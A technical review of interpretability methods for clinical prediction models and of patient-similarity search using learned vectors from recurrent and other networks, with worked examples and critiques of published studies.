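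Yeo and colleagues warn that much of the advantage came from the labels. When they removed the labels and had another language model judge the explanations, TI-SAE beat integrated gradients by only 24 to 23 on clinical concepts. When they instead had Claude group the readings from integrated gradients into concepts for each patient, integrated gradients won 39 to 11. A capable language model can evidently write a convincing clinical account from either method's output.

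The researchers defend the labels by arguing that they summarise evidence from many patients, which only a shared dictionary can provide. This helps in an audit, because reviewers can check one label against hundreds of cases, but it doesn't make the account of a single patient any more faithful.

### Why 77% and 21% measure different things

Yeo and colleagues also retrained their method with three random seeds. Matched entries had an average decoder cosine of 0.724, and 77% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main measurements. This result can't be compared directly with the 21% that Sainsbury and colleagues found, although it looks far more stable.

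The 21% is the share of entries whose directions in the hidden state stayed close across every pair of runs. The 0.724 is an average from comparing lists of measurement weights instead of directions. Two entries can have nearly the same list but opposite meanings. For example, TI-SAE's dictionary has one entry for severe acidosis and another for stable acid–base balance, and both list total carbon dioxide and base excess. The first is associated with 5.5 times the odds of death, and the second with about a seventh of the odds.

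The lists are also weak evidence of what a particular model has learned. When Yeo and colleagues compared dictionaries from different models, 78% to 88% of matched entries shared at least two main measurements, about as many as when they retrained a dictionary on the same model. The overlap probably comes from which measurements go together in the data and from the penalty for mixing organ systems.

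A more telling measure is the correlation between matched entries' responses to the same patients, which was 0.41 across seeds, compared with 0.09 for a random baseline. The explanations were much more consistent when the researchers kept one dictionary and retrained only the selector. Across five seeds, the selectors' rankings of the entries had an average correlation of 0.87.

### What would carry over to an LSTM or GRU

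FlatASCEND and four of the five models in the TI-SAE study are transformers, and the fifth is the Mamba hybrid. Nobody appears to have published a dictionary-learning study of a clinical LSTM or GRU.

The closest work is on language models with a recurrent memory. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studied models that store their memory in a matrix, including Mamba-2. In Gated DeltaNet, the main design in the study, each word adds a matrix made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. Young trained a dictionary of entries with the same form, then replaced one of the model's updates with a dictionary entry and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this kept the output closer to the original than deleting the update did.

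The replacement worked almost as well in Mamba-2, at 88.1%, but no better than chance in a larger Gated DeltaNet model. Fewer than 1% of the entries recurred across seeds, but Young required a cosine similarity above 0.9, which is much stricter than the 0.7 in the FlatASCEND study.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder needs only a collection of vectors, so researchers could train one on an LSTM's hidden states without changing the method. For the 2,000 numbers in *Doctor AI*'s hidden state, a dictionary eight times as large, as in the FlatASCEND study, would have 16,000 entries. Naming them would take care, because the state carries old information forward. An entry could be active at hour 30 because of a creatinine result from hour 5. It might help to train the dictionary on what changes at each step, which in a GRU is

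$$h_t - h_{t-1} = (1 - z_t) \circ (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$$

where $z_t$ is the update gate and $\tilde{h}_t$ is the candidate state. An entry would then be active when the network takes in the creatinine result, and not for as long as it remembers it.

The effects of editing an entry would be harder to predict in an LSTM or GRU than in Gated DeltaNet. In Gated DeltaNet, the gates that make a stored update fade don't depend on the memory itself, and Young's formula predicted an edit's effect on the output almost exactly for the entries tested. An LSTM or GRU uses its old state to help set the next gates, so an edit changes how the network processes everything that follows. Researchers would have to rerun the network to measure the effect.

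TI-SAE would need more adaptation for an LSTM that reads hourly data, because the LSTM produces one vector per hour with all the measurements mixed together. An entry couldn't be connected to creatinine or urine output, since neither would have its own vector. Mixing also seems to be why TI-SAE did poorly on STraTS, which repeatedly averages its vectors in a way that makes them more alike. When Yeo and colleagues replaced that step with a standard one, TI-SAE's score for predicting death rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the 0.048 for integrated gradients.

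The kidney injury network would be a good first test. If a dictionary trained on its recurrent layers contained an entry for dialysis, reviewers could switch the entry off and count how many alerts disappeared.

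## Turning a patient's history into a vector for similarity search

When no guideline fits a patient, a doctor may want to know how similar patients fared under each possible treatment. Randomised trials often provide no answer, because they leave out many of the people doctors see. In *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (2014), Longhurst, Harrington and Shah proposed a button in the record system that would let doctors consult the records of past patients during a visit. The questions doctors asked would also help researchers decide which trials to run.

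*It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) describes a version tried at Stanford, in which a doctor sends a question to a small team of physicians and data specialists instead of pressing a button. The team finds the relevant patients and writes a report. One doctor asked whether people with a mildly raised level of free light chains, which are fragments of antibodies, go on to develop cancer. The team defined the group by exact ranges for age, test results and diagnosis codes. They found 760 patients who fitted the definition and 1,012 with normal results, and matched the groups on characteristics such as age, sex and earlier diagnoses. The patients with raised levels had significantly worse survival free of blood cancer. Gombar and colleagues estimate that each answer costs about $550.

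In this service, experts decide what "similar" means, and anyone can read their definition. Lipton and colleagues hoped to use a network's internal vectors instead. Searching these vectors is fast and can use the whole record, but which patients count as similar depends on how researchers trained the network.

### From a record to a list of neighbours

Allam, Dittberner and colleagues (2020) reviewed 125 papers for *Patient Similarity Analysis with Longitudinal Health Data* and found a common procedure. Researchers condense each patient's record, choose a measure of similarity, and then group the patients or predict an outcome from the most similar ones. If they use a recurrent network, they run the trained network over every record and store one vector per patient. For a new patient, they run it again, compare the resulting vector with the stored ones, and return the few patients whose vectors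 are closest.

Two common measures are the Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between two vectors, and the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}, \qquad \cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\,y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

They can give different neighbours. The invented two-number network in the first section gave a patient with hypertension, diabetes and breathlessness a hidden state of (0.70, 0.68) and a 36% risk of heart failure. Suppose the database contains two other patients, P and Q.

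| Patient | Vector | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.35, 0.34) | 0.49 | 1.00 | 9% |
| Q | (0.70, 0.40) | 0.28 | 0.97 | 25% |

Q is nearer by Euclidean distance, but P is the better match by cosine, because its vector points in the same direction and cosine ignores length. In this network the length carries information about risk, so cosine returns a much healthier patient. *A Study into patient similarity through representation learning from medical records* (Memarzadeh, Ghadiri and colleagues, 2021) lists a third common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the vectors so that numbers that vary widely, or rise and fall together, don't dominate the result.

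Researchers also have to decide which vector to keep. The last hidden state is the simplest choice, since the network has already computed it, but it may have lost much of the information about early events. Averaging the hidden states over time preserves more of the early record but dilutes sudden changes. If a patient deteriorates in the last hour of a three-day stay, only one of the 72 hourly states in the average reflects it. *Unsupervised Representation for EHR Signals and Codes as Patient Status Vector* (2019) describes a compromise that uses the last state for diagnoses, drugs and treatments but combines states from several time windows for vital signs, because those series are much longer.

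A third option is to train an autoencoder to summarise records. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it compresses its input into a short vector, called the bottleneck. In a recurrent autoencoder, the bottleneck is usually a last hidden state, as in the first option, but the network is trained differently.

Suresh, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2017), in *The Use of Autoencoders for Discovering Patient Phenotypes*, trained an LSTM autoencoder on 35,554 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, with 30 measurements per hour. The autoencoder rebuilt the data more accurately than a network with one hidden layer that received all the hours at once, but not always better than a similar network with two hidden layers. They filled missing values with the patient's other readings or the average for all patients, so the autoencoder also learned to rebuild values nobody had measured. They tested only how well the networks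 rebuilt the data, which doesn't establish that patients with similar vectors are medically similar.

### An LSTM that accounts for time between visits

An ordinary LSTM updates its memory in the same way whether the last visit was a week or two years ago, unless researchers add the gap as an input. Baytas, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Patient Subtyping via Time-Aware LSTM Networks*, built the gap into the memory itself. Their network, the T-LSTM, splits the old memory $C_{t-1}$ into two parts:

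$$C^S_{t-1} = \tanh(W_d\,C_{t-1} + b_d) \qquad \text{(short-term)}$$
$$C^T_{t-1} = C_{t-1} - C^S_{t-1} \qquad \text{(long-term)}$$

It then shrinks only the short-term part, by a factor $g$ that depends on the time $\Delta t$ since the last visit, and adds the parts back together:

$$C^*_{t-1} = C^T_{t-1} + g(\Delta t)\,C^S_{t-1}$$

From there it works like an ordinary LSTM, with the adjusted memory in place of the old one:

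$$C_t = f_t \circ C^*_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, and $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new material. Suppose one entry of the memory is 0.9, of which 0.6 is short-term and 0.3 is long-term, and $g$ is $1/\Delta t$, with $\Delta t$ in months. After a gap of one month the entry is still 0.9. After three months it is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and after a year it is 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35. It never falls below 0.3, because $g$ shrinks only the short-term part.

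Baytas and colleagues recommend $1/\Delta t$ for short gaps. For long gaps, their printed formula is $1/(e + \Delta t)$, where $e$ is about 2.718, but it is probably missing a logarithm. As printed, it would keep only 27% of the short-term memory after one month. With a logarithm, $1/\log(e + \Delta t)$ would keep 76% after one month and 30% after 26 months.

The names "short-term" and "long-term" describe what the formula does to each part. Training determines what each part contains, and nothing guarantees that diabetes will end up in one and a chest infection in the other. The discount is also incomplete, because the previous hidden state still affects the gates and the new material at full strength, however long the gap.

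To get one vector per patient, Baytas and colleagues used T-LSTMs as the encoder and decoder of an autoencoder. The decoder starts from the encoder's final hidden state and final memory, and rebuilds the visits from last to first. Training minimises the total squared error:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert X_i - \hat{X}_i \rVert^2$$

where $X_i$ is a visit, $\hat{X}_i$ is the rebuilt version and $L$ is the number of visits. The researchers kept only the hidden state as the patient's vector. Since the decoder also receives the memory, the vector may lack some of what the decoder needs to rebuild the record.

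They then grouped the vectors with k-means, which divides patients into a chosen number of groups, $k$, and places each patient in the group with the nearest centre. It can assign a new patient in the same way.

### How the researchers judged the groups

The first test used artificial series from four known groups, with some time steps removed at random. Baytas and colleagues scored the results with the Rand index, the share of pairs of series that the method correctly puts together or keeps apart. Over ten runs, the T-LSTM averaged 0.96 and an ordinary LSTM 0.90. A version that applied the time discount to the forget gate instead of the memory averaged 0.85. Random assignment to four equal groups would score about 0.63, so these scores are closer to chance than they look.

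The second test used data from 654 people in the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, a long-running study that includes healthy volunteers. Their visits were one to 26 months apart. The encoder read 319 features, such as symptoms, sleep problems and depression scores. The decoder predicted 82 other measures of disease progression instead of rebuilding those features, so the network was no longer strictly an autoencoder.

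Nobody knew the correct groups, so Baytas and colleagues tried several values of $k$ and settled on two groups. They compared the groups at six years of follow-up and counted how many characteristics differed with a p-value below 0.05, treating a higher count as a sign of more sensible groups. The T-LSTM's groups differed on five characteristics, compared with three for the forget-gate version. The ordinary LSTM found very few differences and put most people in one group.

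This count is weak evidence that the groups are real subtypes. Three of the five differences found with the T-LSTM are readings from the same kind of brain scan, which measures part of the dopamine system, so they are hardly independent. The researchers also concluded that one of the groups could be considered the Parkinson's patients. If so, the method may mainly have separated people with the disease from people without it, instead of finding subtypes. But this interpretation is uncertain too, because the supposed Parkinson's group had lower scan readings, as expected, but scored higher on two cognitive tests. The researchers treat those higher scores as typical of Parkinson's, although higher scores on both tests mean better performance.

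The time discount has had mixed results. *GRU-TV* (Liu, Gao and Gou, 2022) tested the T-LSTM on four prediction tasks with intensive care data. Its average AUROC was 0.853, compared with 0.879 for a plain GRU. When 30% of the time steps were randomly removed, which made the gaps more uneven, the T-LSTM scored 0.819 and the GRU 0.780. The discount therefore seems more useful for irregular outpatient visits than for closely spaced readings in intensive care.

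### Learning similarity from labelled pairs

Researchers can also decide in advance which patients count as similar and train a network to reproduce those labels. *Measuring Patient Similarities via a Deep Architecture with Medical Concept Embedding* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2019) counted two patients as similar if they shared one of four conditions: diabetes, heart failure, obesity or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The study included 7,135 patients and excluded anyone with more than one of these conditions.

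They represented each patient as a matrix with one column per visit, which preserves the order of events. They learned a vector of 50 numbers for each diagnosis and drug code from the records of 218,680 patients, giving similar vectors to codes that tend to occur around the same time. As in RETAIN, each visit's column is the sum of its codes' vectors.

Since patients have different numbers of visits, Zhu and colleagues could not compare the matrices entry by entry. They tried two statistical measures of association that need no labels, the RV coefficient for linear relationships and the distance correlation for nonlinear ones. They also trained a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the record and keeps each detector's strongest response. This gives every patient a vector of the same length. The similarity of patients $a$ and $b$ is then

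$$\mathrm{sim}(x_a, x_b) = x_a^{\top} M\,x_b$$

where $M$ is a matrix that the network learns from the labelled pairs. It determines how much each combination of detected patterns counts towards similarity.

The researchers used these similarities to sort patients into four groups and compared the groups with the true conditions. They then repeated the test without the codes that identified the conditions. The table shows the Rand index.

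| Method | All codes | Identifying codes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.989 | 0.749 |
| Distance correlation | 0.671 | 0.627 |
| RV coefficient | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| K-means on the learned code vectors | 0.663 | 0.655 |

With all the codes, the network could rely on the diagnosis itself, so its score of 0.989 is little evidence of how well it captures similarity. Random grouping would score about 0.62 here, so the methods without labels barely beat chance. The network's 0.749 is a real improvement but far below the near-perfect result in the first column.

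In *Deep Patient Similarity Learning for Personalized Healthcare*, Suo, Ma and colleagues (2018) set a harder and more useful task. They used insurance claims from 9,528 patients who developed diabetes, obesity or COPD, and gave the network only the visits before the first diagnosis. Two patients counted as similar if they later received the same diagnosis.

Suo and colleagues trained a convolutional network in two ways. One version looks at a pair of patients and estimates the probability that they belong together. The other uses a triplet loss, which compares a patient $p$ with one who has the same label, $p^+$, and one who has a different label, $p^-$:

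$$L = \max\big(0,\; d^2(p, p^+) + m - d^2(p, p^-)\big)$$

Here $m$ is a margin. If the squared distances are 0.5 to the matching patient and 0.6 to the other, and $m = 0.2$, the loss is 0.1. Training then pulls the matching patient closer and pushes the other away until the other's squared distance is larger by at least 0.2.

The researchers predicted a new patient's disease by taking the most common disease among the five nearest patients. Predictions were correct for 84.4% of patients with the pair version and 77.4% with the triplet version, compared with 70.9% using the best older method of learning a distance. Using the raw codes, they were correct for 59.8% with cosine distance and 56.6% with Euclidean distance. Always guessing the most common disease would have been correct for about 36%. Suo and colleagues did not compare these results with a network trained directly to predict the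 disease, so the study doesn't establish that searching for similar patients improves the prediction.

The more accurate version is less convenient for search because it only scores pairs of patients, so a hospital would have to compare each new patient with everyone in the database. The triplet version gives each patient a vector that the hospital can store and look up quickly.

### What each training goal keeps and discards

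An autoencoder learns to reconstruct its entire input, so its vector keeps the information that most reduces reconstruction error, such as measurements that vary widely. Losing a rare diagnosis that fills one position out of 40,000 adds almost nothing to that error, even if the diagnosis determines how the patient should be treated.

Forecasting changes what the vector needs to hold. *Improving Clinical Predictions through Unsupervised Time Series Representation Learning* (2018) describes an LSTM encoder whose decoder predicts the next $T$ time steps instead of rebuilding the previous ones:

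$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \lVert x_{t+\tau} - \hat{x}_{t+\tau} \rVert^2$$

An encoder trained to predict the next entry in a patient's record should keep whatever affects the patient's future and can drop past events that no longer matter. But the next entry often reflects routine care. In the *Doctor AI* study, repeating a patient's most frequent codes gave a fairly good forecast, so the encoder's vector may partly represent the patient's usual appointments.

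A model's forecasts can serve as a vector that people can read. In *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (2026), each number in a patient's vector is a weighted sum of the model's predicted probabilities of one clinical event over future periods. A doctor could see that two patients are neighbours because, for example, both have a high predicted chance of developing diabetes. The vector shows what the model predicts, but not which past events led to the prediction.

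The narrowest training goal is to predict a single outcome. The invented heart failure network computes risk from $3a + 2b$, so a patient at (0.90, 0.38) has the same predicted risk as the one at (0.70, 0.68). Yet they are 0.36 apart, while Q, with a risk of only 25%, is 0.28 away. Weng and Szolovits described this bias towards the training task. According to *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data* (2026), this bias carries over when researchers reuse the vectors for similarity search.

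Training on labelled pairs makes the vector keep the differences that separate the labels, and the triplet loss removes other differences. In the study by Suo and colleagues, a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old who were both about to develop diabetes counted as a match, so training moved their vectors closer together, although a doctor choosing a treatment would probably want them kept apart.

The four goals do little to help answer the doctor's question about treatment. A fair comparison of two treatments needs patients who were alike in whatever led their doctors to choose one or the other, and none of the goals specifically rewards a network for recording those factors.

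### Vectors from large pretrained models

Researchers now often take patient vectors from models pretrained on large collections of records, usually by predicting the next event. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) shows that one common way of preparing the training data gives patients with long histories far more influence. In its data, a typical record contained around 100 events, but most of the events used in training came from records with around 10,000. The resulting vectors may therefore suit people with long illnesses better than people who rarely see a doctor.

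Many of these models also make little use of exact timing and measured values. Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026), in *One Loss to Rule Them All*, trained models to predict both when an event would happen and what value it would have. Across several datasets and model designs, the resulting vectors were more useful for new tasks than those from next-event prediction.

General language models can produce patient vectors too. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) used Qwen3-Emb-8B, a model that turns text into vectors, on health records written out as text. A logistic regression on these vectors predicted outcomes about as well as one on vectors from CLMBR-T-Base, a model pretrained on health records. Joining the two vectors worked better than using either alone. These tests didn't look up neighbours, so they can't show which vector would find the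 most similar patients.

The gain over simple summaries can also be small. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) compares a transformer's vector with the Elixhauser score, a standard measure of how many other illnesses a patient has. The vector predicted 93 outcomes better, but the median gain in AUROC was only 0.006. It also captured differences between patients that a single score cannot, such as the variety of their diagnoses and how often they used the hospital. These differences may matter more for similarity than for prediction.

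Some systems use the neighbours only as input to another model. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) introduces PRISM, which stores one vector of 512 numbers for each hospital encounter and another for the patient's electrocardiogram. PRISM finds the three nearest neighbours for each by cosine similarity, averages their vectors and passes the two averages to a language model. The two sets of neighbours can be different people, and a doctor could not learn much from the averages.

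Other systems are meant for clinicians to consult directly. *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022), from the health record software company Epic, announced a pilot of a tool much like the green button, starting with hypertension. Epic says the tool shows how similar patients responded to the treatments a doctor is considering. A companion tool puts doctors in touch with others who may have seen a similar rare case.

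*VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a patient search designed for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists discuss cancer cases. The search filters 1,180 patients by diagnosis and whether the cancer has spread, then combines three separate similarity scores, because a single distance between vectors can't suit every question. To estimate a drug's side effects, doctors need to find patients whose tumours have the same genetic driver, but to decide on surgery after a failed treatment, they need patients with a similar treatment history.

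A simpler measure has also outperformed a learned vector. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares two ways of finding similar patients to help predict death and readmission. One is the cosine similarity of vectors from StageNet, a recurrent network. The other is the Jaccard similarity of recent codes, which is the number of codes two patients share divided by the number of distinct codes that either has. If one patient has sepsis, diabetes and kidney injury and another has sepsis, diabetes and pneumonia, they share two of four codes, so the score is 0.5. Jaccard similarity on codes from the last two visits gave better predictions on both tasks and was about 19% faster. The researchers suggest that a learned vector can place sepsis and septic shock close together because they are related, although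 septic shock is much more deadly. A doctor can also see from the shared codes why the search returned a particular patient.

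## Whether the nearest patients are clinically similar

A search over patient vectors always returns a match, even if no past patient was much like the one the doctor is treating. The nearest patients are useful only if they resemble the current patient in ways that matter for the doctor's question, and they may not for several reasons. Much of the evidence comes from transformers, image models and recommender systems, but the same reasons apply to the hidden states of recurrent networks.

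### Equal risk, different illness

If two diseases carry the same risk of an outcome, representing them differently doesn't improve the predictions of a network trained only on that outcome. For example, a hypothetical network might calculate the risk of death in hospital from two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as $\sigma(4a + 2b - 3)$.

| Patient | Illness | Vector | Predicted risk | Distance from new patient |
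|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patient | Severe pneumonia | (0.80, 0.30) | 69% | – |
| R | Liver failure | (0.78, 0.34) | 69% | 0.04 |
| S | Mild pneumonia | (0.40, 0.20) | 27% | 0.41 |

Patient S would be more useful to a doctor choosing an antibiotic, but the search ranks patient R first. Measuring the network's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because its prediction for R may still be good.

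*A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data* describes the same danger using the example of two kinds of anaemia, which a model trained on another outcome might merge. The paper illustrates this with a diagram but does not measure it, because the researchers had removed the outcome labels from their data.

*Learning temporal embeddings from electronic health records of chronic kidney disease patients* (Kumar, Cypko and Amft, 2026) provides related evidence from recurrent networks. Using 10,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the study trained three LSTMs to distinguish the recorded stages of kidney disease: a plain one, one with attention and one that took account of time gaps. When the resulting vectors were used to predict death in intensive care, the AUROC was 0.89 for the plain LSTM and 0.90 for the other two. The models differed more when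 the vectors were used to identify the stage of disease, with accuracies of 63% for the plain LSTM, 68% with attention and 74% for the time-aware version. Comparing the three only on predicting death would therefore have given almost no reason to prefer the time-aware LSTM, even though it separated the stages best.

### The same predictions with different neighbours

Even for a single network, the predictions don't determine which patients are closest. Suppose the last layer before the output holds two numbers for each patient, and the network multiplies them by 1.5 and 0.6 and adds the results. If we triple the second number for every patient and multiply it by 0.2 instead of 0.6, every prediction stays the same, but the distances between patients change, and so can which patients are closest.

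| Patient | Original vector | Distance from A | Rescaled vector | Distance from A | Score in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.0, 0.1) | – | (2.0, 0.3) | – | 3.06 |
| B | (2.1, 0.6) | 0.51 | (2.1, 1.8) | 1.50 | 3.51 |
| C | (1.4, 0.1) | 0.60 | (1.4, 0.3) | 0.60 | 2.16 |

Patient A's nearest neighbour was B and is now C. The same thing can happen with any matrix $D$ that can be undone. If $h$ is the vector and $W$ holds the output weights, we can replace them with

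$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}$$

and the output is unchanged, because $W'h' = Wh$.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made such replacements in two small image networks. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but the ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.72 with the original ten. This means that about eight in ten neighbours stayed, so fewer changed than the 28% Cain reports. In the second network, a stronger distortion that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the single nearest neighbour in about 37% of cases. Cain chose these distortions, so the figures show how much neighbours can change, not how much they would differ between two normally trained networks.

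In practice, training produces one scale, but which one can depend on technical details unrelated to medicine. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for simple recommender systems, which multiply a user's vector by an item's vector to predict whether the user will like the item. With one penalty on large weights, training leaves the scale of each number in the vectors open. In an extreme case, one permitted choice makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. A different penalty fixes the scale, but it is not known whether this gives the best similarities. Steck and colleagues analysed only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse.

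Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem lies in the training and not in the cosine. If training requires every vector to have a length of 1, nobody can triple one of its numbers without breaking the rule, so the scale is no longer arbitrary. Cosine and Euclidean distance then also rank neighbours identically, because for vectors of length 1

$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(x, y))$$

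Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't solve the problem, because the arbitrary scale has already changed the vectors' directions.

Cain suggests whitening, which rescales a set of vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. This is equivalent to using the Mahalanobis distance and doesn't require retraining the network. Tripling one of the numbers in every vector beforehand would then not change which patients are nearest. But whitening gives a direction that is mostly noise as much influence as one that tracks kidney function. Both fixes make the distances well defined without making them clinically meaningful.

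### Record length and hospital habits

Two patients can also be close because their records contain similar amounts of data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients whom anaesthetists rated as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. A network may therefore place two patients with long records close together even when their illnesses have little in common.

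The Austrian transformer in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* had training designed for comparing patients. The researchers made two copies of each hospital history, randomly deleted some visits and diagnoses from each, and trained the model to give both copies similar vectors. The main direction of variation among the vectors tracked age, disease burden and hospital use.

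The researchers then compared people of similar age and sex who had similar predicted risk on a standard comorbidity score. Those whose vectors indicated unusually high risk averaged 5.12 earlier hospital visits and 8.20 distinct diagnoses, compared with 3.21 and 4.58 for those whose vectors indicated unusually low risk. These differences were informative, because 60.6% of the high-risk group died in hospital or developed a second new type of disease within five years, compared with 48.6% of the low-risk group. The vectors also contained more information than the number of visits. But a feature that helps predict illness can still be a poor basis for matching patients if a doctor wants to compare treatments for one disease.

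Hospital routines can have a similar effect. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that staff often take blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A patient who suddenly gets worse, however, may have tests at any hour. The review also describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but part of it later turned out to come from more frequent testing of sicker patients. A network could make a similar error by matching patients according to when nurses drew their blood.

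Such matches may not stay the same when a hospital changes its practices. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) found that patient representations that included the pattern of measurements were especially sensitive to which measurements were available. Predictions from these representations depended on whether the researchers kept recent, evenly spaced or random measurements, even when the number was the same. The study tested only predictions, but if a new testing schedule changes a patient's vector, the nearest patients can change too.

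There is a simple check for this problem, which researchers have used on models that read microscope images of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) takes the 50 nearest neighbours of every image and calculates

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same disease class}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same medical centre}}$$

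adding up both counts over all the images. If an average image has 20 neighbours with the same disease and 40 from the same hospital, $R$ is 0.5, which suggests that the hospital matters more than the disease. The ratio also depends on how many categories there are. With ten equally common diseases and two hospitals of equal size, random neighbours would give 0.2, so 0.5 would be better than chance. Someone checking patient vectors could count neighbours with the same hospital, record length or frequency of testing, and compare each count with what random neighbours would give.

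### Similar for which purpose

The patient search for tumour boards uses several similarity scores because different questions need different matches. This means there is no single correct list of neighbours, which makes a search hard to test. *MED-COPILOT*, a paper on a medical assistant (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026), states that no gold-standard dataset exists for testing searches for similar patients.

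Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, dealt with this by asking about ten kinds of similarity separately. They had 152,552 records for 4,267 Czech patients with breast cancer. They turned each note into a vector, stacked each patient's vectors by date, and compared the stacks. They tried three ways of making the vectors, none of which used a recurrent network, and three ways of comparing the stacks. With variations in vector size and filtering, this gave 42 versions.

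The researchers picked ten typical patients and five comparison patients for each. Three clinicians from a cancer institute rated all 50 pairs from 0 to 10 on each kind of similarity. The researchers then used Kendall's τ to score how well each method's ranking of the five comparison patients agreed with the clinicians' average ranking. Without ties, a τ of 0.62 means that the method puts 81% of pairs of comparison patients in the same order as the clinicians, and a τ of 0 means 50%.

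The best versions had an average τ of 0.31, or about 66% of pairs in the right order. The results for one of them varied widely:

| Kind of similarity | Agreement with clinicians (τ) |
|---|---|
| Treatment type, such as chemotherapy or surgery | 0.62 |
| Family history | 0.62 |
| Overall treatment strategy | 0.47 |
| Type of tumour | 0.37 |
| Allergies | 0.34 |
| Side effects | 0.23 |
| Medical history | 0.16 |
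| Age | 0.15 |
| Medication | 0.15 |
| Social history | 0.05 |

Zelina and colleagues describe the last six as mostly random. For allergies, side effects and social history, the clinicians also agreed poorly with one another, so the method had no reliable answer to reproduce. The method failed on age because the notes don't mention it. A hospital could look up a patient's age in the record instead.

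The study has only ten rankings of five patients, so an average τ of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily arise by chance, and the researchers acknowledge that their results lack robust statistical significance. They also used an earlier version of their system to choose the comparison patients, so that some would be similar, and they picked the best of 42 versions using the same ratings. The 0.31 may therefore be too high for new patients. The results do suggest that one overall similarity score would hide large differences, since the same method can be fairly good at matching treatments and nearly useless at matching medical histories.

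*MedHEB* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn medical information into vectors, also scores different kinds of similarity separately. A result with the same diagnosis scores 1 for diagnosis, but if it is one stage more severe and on the opposite side of the same organ, it scores 0.5 each for severity and side. In another part of the benchmark, which covers 530 searches, a clinician sees two lists of three results, without knowing which model produced each, and picks the better list. This test can show which model is preferable, but the better list may still not be good enough to guide treatment.

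### Comparing vectors with the original measurements

Another measure, the correspondence score of August 2026, doesn't require expert ratings. It measures whether patients who were close in the original data are still close after a model has turned them into vectors. The researchers tested five neural networks for tabular data and six older methods on four sets of blood counts, with 30,000, 500, 377 and 364 records.

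When a model compresses the data, the score combines four measures. One is the share of each patient's nearest neighbours that remain neighbours afterwards. If six of a patient's ten nearest neighbours in the blood counts are still among the ten nearest vectors, the share is 0.6. Another, called trustworthiness, penalises new neighbours who were not close before. The other two compare distances between all pairs of patients. The score is a weighted sum:

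$$S = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

where $M_i$ is the value of one measure and $w_i$ is its weight.

Vectors with about 16 to 32 numbers generally preserved the original relationships best. No method was best on every dataset. On records from Iraq, a neural network called TransTab scored over 125% higher than principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of compressing data, but on the largest dataset PCA scored 39.7% higher than TransTab. The Iraq result is puzzling because PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and with up to 20 numbers for 21 original features it should have preserved most distances well. The gap may partly reflect how the researchers rescaled the four measures before adding them up.

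The weights are another weakness. The researchers chose them separately for each dataset to make the average score high without letting one measure dominate, and no clinician judged which measure mattered more. Trustworthiness had a weight of 0.583 in one dataset and 0.231 in another, so the scores are not comparable between datasets.

The score also assumes that distances between the original measurements correctly reflect how similar patients are. If those distances give as much weight to a harmless difference in platelets as to a dangerous difference in haemoglobin, a vector that preserves them perfectly will repeat the error. A network that learned to ignore the harmless difference would score worse, although a doctor might prefer its matches. The score can therefore show whether a vector distorts the original distances, but not whether two patients are clinically similar. The study did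 not include recurrent networks or records that change over time, and the researchers say they still need to test whether a higher score leads to more reliable clinical analyses.

### Why these two patients matched

A doctor who receives a match usually can't see why the patients were matched. *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes* (Sushil, Šuster and colleagues, 2018) contrasts learned vectors with simpler definitions of similarity. A high score means related diagnoses if a hospital compares patients by their main diagnosis codes, and similar tests if it compares the sets of blood tests they had. With learned vectors, the properties that influence the score "are unknown".

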